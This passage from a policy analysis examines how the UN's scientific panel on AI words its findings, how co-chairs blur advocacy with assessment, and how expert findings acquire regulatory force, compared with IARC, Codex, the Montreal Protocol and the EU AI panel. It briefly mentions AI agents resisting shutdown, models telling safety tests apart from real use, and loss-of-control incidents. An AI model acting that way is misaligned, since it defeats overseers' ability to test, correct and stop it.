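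The UN Panel's wording leans towards early action, because it gives a reason not to wait but no comparable reason to hold back. The AI Safety Report's wording is fairer, though "ineffective interventions" still sounds less alarming than "potentially serious negative impacts". An ineffective rule can also do serious harm, for instance by keeping a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals.

A supporter of the UN Panel's wording could reply that the two errors are unequal, because governments can repeal a bad rule but can't recall an open model after its release. That is a good argument about open models, but it is weaker for a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, because the company can change it or switch it off. A panel should therefore judge for each risk whether waiting is the worse error, instead of building the answer into a general phrase.

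The word "dilemma" also suggests that a government has only two choices. An honest broker would look for more choices, and a map would show the values behind each one. For the risk that AI agents resist being shut down, the result might look like this.

| Path | If the danger is serious | If the danger is slight | Who might prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits now | Protection starts early, if the limits work | Users lose benefits, and the limits may be hard to repeal | People who would rather pay a needless cost than risk severe harm |
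| Wait for stronger evidence | Harm may come first | No needless limits | People who want proof before the state restricts anyone |
| Limits that begin if a test result crosses an agreed line | Protection depends on the test | Testing costs only | People who will accept some risk in order to learn more |
| Limits that expire unless renewed | Protection starts early | The cost ends if the government lets the limits lapse | People who fear both errors |

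Even this table needs accompanying evidence. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, so a limit triggered by a test result could take effect too late. Temporary limits may also discourage investment if companies can't tell whether the limits will last.

A neutral version of the dilemma could read: "Evidence about an AI system often arrives after the system is in wide use. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or are hard to remove, while those that wait may face harm that is hard to reverse. Which risk is greater depends on the system and its use." Rudner's argument also applies here, because deciding when there is enough evidence to act means deciding which error would be worse. Governments have to make that decision, and a panel can help by estimating both errors.

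### "Do not wait"

Remarks at a report's launch can undo its careful wording. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the press conference on 1 July 2026 by drawing what he called "a single lesson" from the report, and he told governments "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

Guterres's instruction to governments didn't breach the UN Panel's mandate, because he isn't a member of the Panel and urging governments to act is part of a Secretary-General's job. He called it "my message" and left the co-chairs to present the findings, "in full respect for the Panel's independence".

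He was less careful in a written statement for the press release. In the version the United Nations published, he said that the report's message was clear and included the warning that "the cost of waiting is rising". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's descriptions of the evidence dilemma don't estimate that cost or show that it is rising. On its web page, the Panel printed only the first two sentences of his statement, which end just before this claim.

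Other UN outlets blurred the roles further. UN News (2026) attributed a political official's judgement about the rising cost of waiting to Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair. *AI explained* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), correctly described the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", but its headline was about why the world needs to act now. A reader in a hurry could reasonably conclude that the scientists had called for action.

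### What chairs and members say in their own names

At the press conference, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations. One asked why the Panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". An AFP reporter objected that 30 years ago the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that he and Ressa also take part in policy debates outside the Panel.

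Ressa showed how to make a change of role clear. When a reporter asked what would happen if governments ignored the findings, she said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" and then suggested that journalists take the issue to the public.

Later Ressa gave no such warning. "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself", she said, adding that the report was "very firm" on this point. The report instead predicts that governance that targets only what AI systems produce will fall behind systems built to spread persuasive content. Ressa had turned this finding into an instruction and attributed it to the Panel. A government could accept the finding and still decline to regulate the systems, perhaps out of concern for free speech.

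Bengio has done something similar. ITU quoted him, as the Panel's co-chair, saying "we need a coordinated international and democratic approach". The co-chairs also published a joint message with the report. According to Media Rights Agenda, they wrote that the race for competitive advantage is creating risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" and that AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The message is separate from the report, but the Panel's website offers both on the same page. Readers can't tell whether the other 38 members agree with the message.

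The press release for the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also mixed advice with findings. It quoted one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", then a few paragraphs later described the Panel's reports as non-prescriptive. Quoting only Lu's preceding sentence, that existing practices may not be enough as agents become more capable, would have given readers the finding without the advice.

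Scientists who have studied a danger for years still have as much right as anyone to suggest what to do about it. There is also some evidence that advocacy does less damage than panels fear. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 1,200 Americans read a statement by an invented climate scientist. His credibility fell noticeably only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he supported other kinds of action. But the experiment tested one scientist speaking for himself, so it can't show how a government that already distrusts the UN Panel would react to advocacy by its co-chairs.

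### The IPCC's rules for speaking in public

The IPCC learned to make these distinctions after some embarrassment. In July 2010 its chair advised contributors to its next assessment to "keep a distance from the media". Ten days later he apologised in a letter, explaining that he had meant only to ask new authors not to speak "on behalf of the IPCC" (IPCC, 2010). The InterAcademy Council then recommended guidelines on who could speak for the organisation, and the IPCC accepted guidance on communications in May 2011 (IPCC, 2011).

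An IPCC draft strategy (2012) stated that the organisation "does not engage in advocacy and does not provide policy recommendations". In the current version, the IPCC (2018) cites the principle that its reports should be neutral on policy, though they may deal objectively with factors relevant to applying particular policies. An IPCC author can therefore explain how a carbon tax has worked without supporting one.

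An implementation plan by the IPCC (2016) makes its Executive Committee responsible for day-to-day communications. The IPCC also cautions people who speak on its behalf about advocating in public or expressing personal opinions on climate change. This is narrower than the 2010 advice because it applies only to those representatives and doesn't tell every author to avoid journalists.

The UN Panel does not appear to have published rules of this kind. It could adopt the IPCC's distinction and specify how it applies to co-chairs. When representing the Panel at a launch, they would keep to findings that the members had agreed on. Elsewhere, they could give their own opinions under their own names, if they said at the start that they were doing so. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published for the launch of the AI Safety Report, shows why this disclaimer matters. Its headline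 quotes Bengio as saying that "the ball is in policymakers' hands", and the line below introduces him as the report's chair.

Someone on the Panel should also apply the sentence test to every quotation in a press release and move signed messages to a separate page. The Panel can't control what the Secretary-General says, but it can ask to see any sentence that begins "the report's message is" before the UN publishes it. If a news outlet attributes an official's words to a co-chair, the Panel should ask for a correction the same day.

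## Keeping an assessment from acquiring regulatory force

A panel can't control how others use its findings, however carefully it words them. A legislature can ban anything the panel puts in a certain category, or require a warning label for it. The panel still has no power to make rules, but its next finding will then have legal consequences, and its members will know that while they write it.

### Glyphosate and California's warning law

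The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether chemicals and other agents can cause cancer (hazard). They don't assess how probable cancer is at a given level of exposure (risk). In the preamble to its reports, IARC (2019) said that it identifies hazards even where the risk appears low, and that it makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation. The preamble in force in 2015 had a similar disclaimer.

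In March 2015, a group of 17 experts convened by IARC classified glyphosate, then the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found sufficient evidence of cancer in laboratory animals but only limited evidence in people.

The classification had a legal effect in California because of Proposition 65, a law that voters passed in 1986. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list, and the state must list any substance that IARC identifies as a human or animal carcinogen. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) added glyphosate in July 2017. OEHHA's *Glyphosate and Proposition 65* acknowledges that the US Environmental Protection Agency, two European agencies and the UN's pesticide experts reached different conclusions, but says that scientific disagreement "does not affect the Proposition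 65 listing".

California's rule therefore depended only on the category in the assessment. Glyphosate would still have gone on the list even if one of the 17 experts had written an excellent dissent.

Some of the disagreement arose because the agencies asked different questions. In 2016 the UN's pesticide experts found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet, which could be true even if glyphosate is a hazard at higher exposures. But the EPA and the European Chemicals Agency also assessed the hazard and disagreed with IARC, so part of the dispute is about how to interpret the evidence. The dispute remains unresolved, and in 2022 a federal appeals court found that the EPA had not adequately supported its conclusion.

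IARC doesn't calculate safe doses, so California had to supply one. OEHHA's *Glyphosate* gives a level of 1,100 micrograms a day, and businesses don't have to warn people about exposure below that level. The state sets such levels so that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people.

OEHHA's *Glyphosate Listed Effective July 7, 2017* (2017) records that Monsanto, which made Roundup, sued to keep glyphosate off the list and lost in the trial court. On appeal, the company argued that voters had unlawfully given law-making power to a foreign body. A state appeals court rejected this in 2018, holding that the voters had made the basic policy choice themselves. Farm groups successfully challenged the warning requirement. In November 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stops California from enforcing it for glyphosate, because the state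 can't force businesses to endorse a contested scientific claim. Glyphosate remains on the list, but sellers don't have to warn anyone about it.

Thousands of cancer patients also sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, and their lawyers used the IARC classification as evidence. One patient, John Durnell, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. The majority reasoned that federal law forbids states to add to federal labelling requirements, and that the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the real federal requirement was the general ban on misbranding, which Missouri's rule matched.

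A nationwide settlement was already pending, and a Missouri judge approved it on 20 November. Bayer, which denies that Roundup causes cancer, will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Opponents can still appeal. Bayer has also changed the formula of the Roundup it sells to households and considered withdrawing the product from American farms.

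IARC ordered none of this, and the 17 scientists were not solely responsible for it, since the patients' lawyers could also cite the underlying studies. But the classification gave the lawyers a short, official phrase to put before a jury.

### Food standards and trade disputes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in the 1960s, adopts international food standards. It separates risk assessment from risk management. Independent scientists estimate how much of a substance a person can safely consume, and governments in the Commission then decide what limit to adopt. In 2003, the Commission agreed on principles that require these functions to stay separate, to protect the science and reduce conflicts of interest. The scientists and governments are still expected to talk to each other.

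Codex standards are voluntary, but they have carried legal weight since 1995 because of a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. If a country's rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes they are lawful. A country may set stricter rules, but it needs a scientific justification if a trading partner challenges them.

In 1995 governments in the Commission adopted limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Canada challenged the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with these hormones, and in 1998 the WTO's appeal judges found that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The next year the United States won the right to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. A toxicologist's estimate had helped support a trade sanction, but only after a vote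 by governments, a treaty and a court case.

The vote matters because it makes the political decision visible. In 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The experts' estimate of a safe intake stayed the same, so nobody had to pretend that the science had changed.

Codex can't separate the functions completely. Its experts propose the residue limits that governments vote on, and any safety margin involves a judgement about how cautious to be. The Commission addresses this with a "risk assessment policy", a set of guidelines agreed in advance for the judgements that experts will have to make. This is a practical response to Rudner's argument that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. An AI panel could similarly ask governments whether to count borderline translation errors as dangerous. It would have to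 ask before anyone knew how many there were, because governments that had seen the results could choose the rule that suited them.

### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The experts who advise on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, come closer to regulating. Their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel may make technical recommendations when states ask for them, but its terms of reference bar it from recommending policy. The panel must develop its reports by consensus and reflect minority views appropriately.

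One of its committees deals with methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for pest control on goods in transit and for "critical uses". To get a critical-use exemption, a government must show that its farmers have no technically and economically feasible alternative and that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market. The committee examines each request and recommends a quantity, which may be less than the government wanted, or zero. The treaty's member states then decide. In March 2004 they allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes for 2005, or 35% of its 1991 use.

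Recommending a specific tonnage for one country's strawberry growers is almost issuing a permit. Governments still make the final decision, and the rule on minority views gives them a way to question the advice. If two committee members thought steam could replace the gas in cool soils, governments would know this before they voted. California's officials had no such decision to make once IARC had published its classification.

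Even the treaty members' decisions didn't have the same legal force everywhere. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that it could not enforce their decisions on methyl bromide as law, because these were political commitments between governments.

### The EU panel's alerts

The European Union has an AI panel to support enforcement of its AI Act. The panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the Act. They can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's test for systemic risk.

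The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the rules:

- **Voting:** an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, not only of those who vote. With 60 members that means 31, so an alert with 30 in favour, 10 against and 20 absent would fail.
- **Response:** the AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. It either closes the alert or starts measures, which can include demanding documents, evaluating the model, or telling the company to restrict or withdraw it.
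- **Information:** if a third of the members agree, which is 20 out of 60, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. The Office can refuse.

The AI Office decides whether to act on an alert, so the panel is still not a regulator. But if the Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. The panel can therefore both issue an alert and help shape the response. An alert must give reasons, but the regulation doesn't require it to include minority views, which is a weakness when as many as 29 members may have disagreed.

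The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the UN Panel's. Members of the EU panel can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The stricter rules make sense because an alert could cost a provider's competitor a great deal of money.

The Commission appointed the experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* reports that they held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The page, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't issued one, because the regulation's requirement that the Commission publish the panel's opinions and recommendations doesn't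 mention alerts.

### How close the UN Panel is to regulation

| Experts | What they produce | Who can attach a consequence | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Reports and briefs | Any government, though none appears to have done so | None at present |
| IARC | A hazard category | Legislators and courts | A place on California's list; use as evidence in lawsuits |
| Codex's scientific advisers | Safe intakes and proposed limits | Governments in Codex, then the WTO | An advantage or disadvantage in a trade dispute |
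| Montreal Protocol committee | Recommended exemptions | The treaty's member states | Permission to use a restricted gas |
| EU panel | Alerts about particular models | The AI Office | An investigation or limits on a model |

In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". IARC could say the same, so the statement describes the UN Panel's powers but doesn't control how others will use its findings. Ethiopia could, for example, forbid hospitals to buy chatbots in any language for which the UN Panel had found them unsafe. If the members then added Tigrinya to a table of those languages, hospitals in northern Ethiopia could lose access to the chatbots, even though the members had meant only to describe how safe they were.

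The United States feared that the Panel would lead to regulation. Before the vote on the Panel's members in February 2026, the American representative invoked national sovereignty and told the UN to concentrate on its core missions "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the UN's record. WTOP also quoted the representative as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." The representative was objecting to both the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

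The objection is wrong about the Panel's existing powers, but it is more reasonable as a prediction about where the Panel and the Dialogue might lead. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that American diplomats demanded a vote on a different resolution that same morning.

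Supporters of the Panel did little to answer that prediction. Uruguay, speaking for developing countries, regretted the vote and noted that those countries had called for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. Spain argued that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Both were defending the international governance that the United States objected to. The European Union and the United Kingdom came closer to an answer by insisting on the Panel's scientific independence. But independence, which protects a finding from political pressure before publication, doesn't stop a legislature from using it afterwards.

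### The call for independent oversight

The question became more pressing on 23 November 2026. At the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados that day, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

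None of the published proposals appears to give the oversight role to the UN Panel. Guterres came close to ruling it out the next day, when he described the existing bodies to the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said the Panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each a voice. He asked states to use both to build cooperation, and separately mentioned independent oversight as something that still had to be created, without naming a body to provide it.

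States could still choose the Panel, because it exists and a new agency would take years to negotiate. They could also give it a smaller role with much the same effect. Guterres wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. If a treaty required companies to test for every risk the Panel identified, each risk added to its annual report would create a new legal duty. The proposal may also change, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026) and his successor will inherit the deadline.

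### Safeguards and their costs

A panel can avoid writing thresholds that a legislator could copy into law. Suppose it wrote that AI agents become dangerous once they can complete 40-hour tasks. METR's interval for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ran from 6 to 98 hours, so nobody could have said whether that model had crossed the threshold. The drawback is that governments need numbers and will find them elsewhere. European legislators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which measures the model's size better than its danger. The panel could help without setting a threshold by describing the evidence at several task lengths, such as 10, 40 and 100 hours, and letting governments choose.

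To avoid decisions that resemble licensing, a panel could bar its members from declaring that a product is safe or that a company has broken the law. Members could still describe what happened in a named incident and what it implies for similar systems. This narrow rule would work better than one against judging single products or companies, which, applied strictly, would have prevented the UN Panel from publishing its September brief on OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident.

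The strongest safeguard is a separate body that makes the decisions, as in Codex. Deciding this way takes longer, and governments may reject good science for bad reasons. The Global Dialogue has no power to adopt standards, so states would have to create a decision-making body to act on the UN Panel's findings, and the United States would presumably oppose that even more strongly than it opposed the Panel. Some governments may then prefer to attach consequences directly to the Panel's findings, although this would leave them with less control.

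Publishing a statement of intended use is easy, but it is the weakest protection. Despite IARC's disclaimer, California acted on the glyphosate classification and lawyers showed it to juries. An AI panel could make its statement more useful by asking legislators to cite a dated report instead of "whatever the panel identifies". They would then have to vote again before a new finding had legal effect. But a July 2026 report could be out of date by the following spring, so legislators will be tempted to write the open-ended version.

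These safeguards can also make a report vaguer. A member worried about lawsuits may replace "this test misses a third of dangerous answers" with "testing could be improved". The panel should keep the precise sentence, because a government needs it to make a decision.

### The argument for giving findings consequences

Some critics would say that a panel's assessments are much more likely to be ignored than to acquire the regulatory force these precautions guard against. The AFP reporter made this argument in telling the UN Panel's co-chairs that 30 years of explaining climate science "didn't work". A company can read that its safety tests are inadequate, agree, and change nothing. California's law at least gave businesses a reason to care what IARC had found.

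The ozone treaty is the best evidence for this view. States made their experts' recommendations a fixed part of an annual decision, and critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide in developed countries fell from about 16,000 tonnes for 2005 to less than 100 tonnes a year by the early 2020s. The expert committee was not the only cause, since farmers were also finding better alternatives, but its yearly review made governments keep explaining why their farmers still needed the gas.

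The glyphosate case suggests that the kind of consequence an assessment has matters more than whether it has one. When the consequence is automatic, nobody weighs the evidence on dose or the contrary findings before it takes effect. The experts also become responsible for a policy choice, because when they decide the evidence is strong enough for a category, they are deciding that a warning should follow.

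A duty to reply would put some pressure on governments without requiring them to follow the UN Panel's findings. The EU requires its AI Office to consider an alert within two weeks, but leaves it free to do nothing. States could similarly agree that each government will publish a response to the Panel's main findings before the next Dialogue, saying what it intends to do or why it intends to do nothing. Small ministries would struggle to answer a long report, so the duty could be limited to five findings a year.

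### Signs that the boundary is moving

The UN Panel's secretariat could check once a year for new laws and contracts that refer to its reports. These signs would deserve attention:

- **Open-ended references:** legislators attach a duty to anything the panel may find in future, as California's voters did with IARC.
- **Requests for verdicts:** governments ask whether a particular model is safe enough to sell, instead of what the evidence shows about models of that kind.
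- **Automatic approval:** the body that is supposed to decide adopts the experts' recommendations year after year without discussing them.
- **Arguments about labels:** companies send lawyers to comment on drafts, and they spend more time on the name of a category than on the evidence for it.
- **Wording chosen for its effect:** members soften a finding to avoid triggering a ban, or strengthen one to cause it.
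- **Powers over companies:** the panel gains the right to demand documents, or companies gain the right to appeal against its findings.
- **Shared members:** the same experts assess the evidence in one body and support enforcement in another.

Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, already sits on the EU panel too, so he could help write a UN brief about an incident and later vote on an alert about the model involved. The Commission's rules don't forbid this, and his expertise is useful to both bodies. But if the EU panel relies on a UN finding that he helped write, he should leave the vote to the other 59 members.
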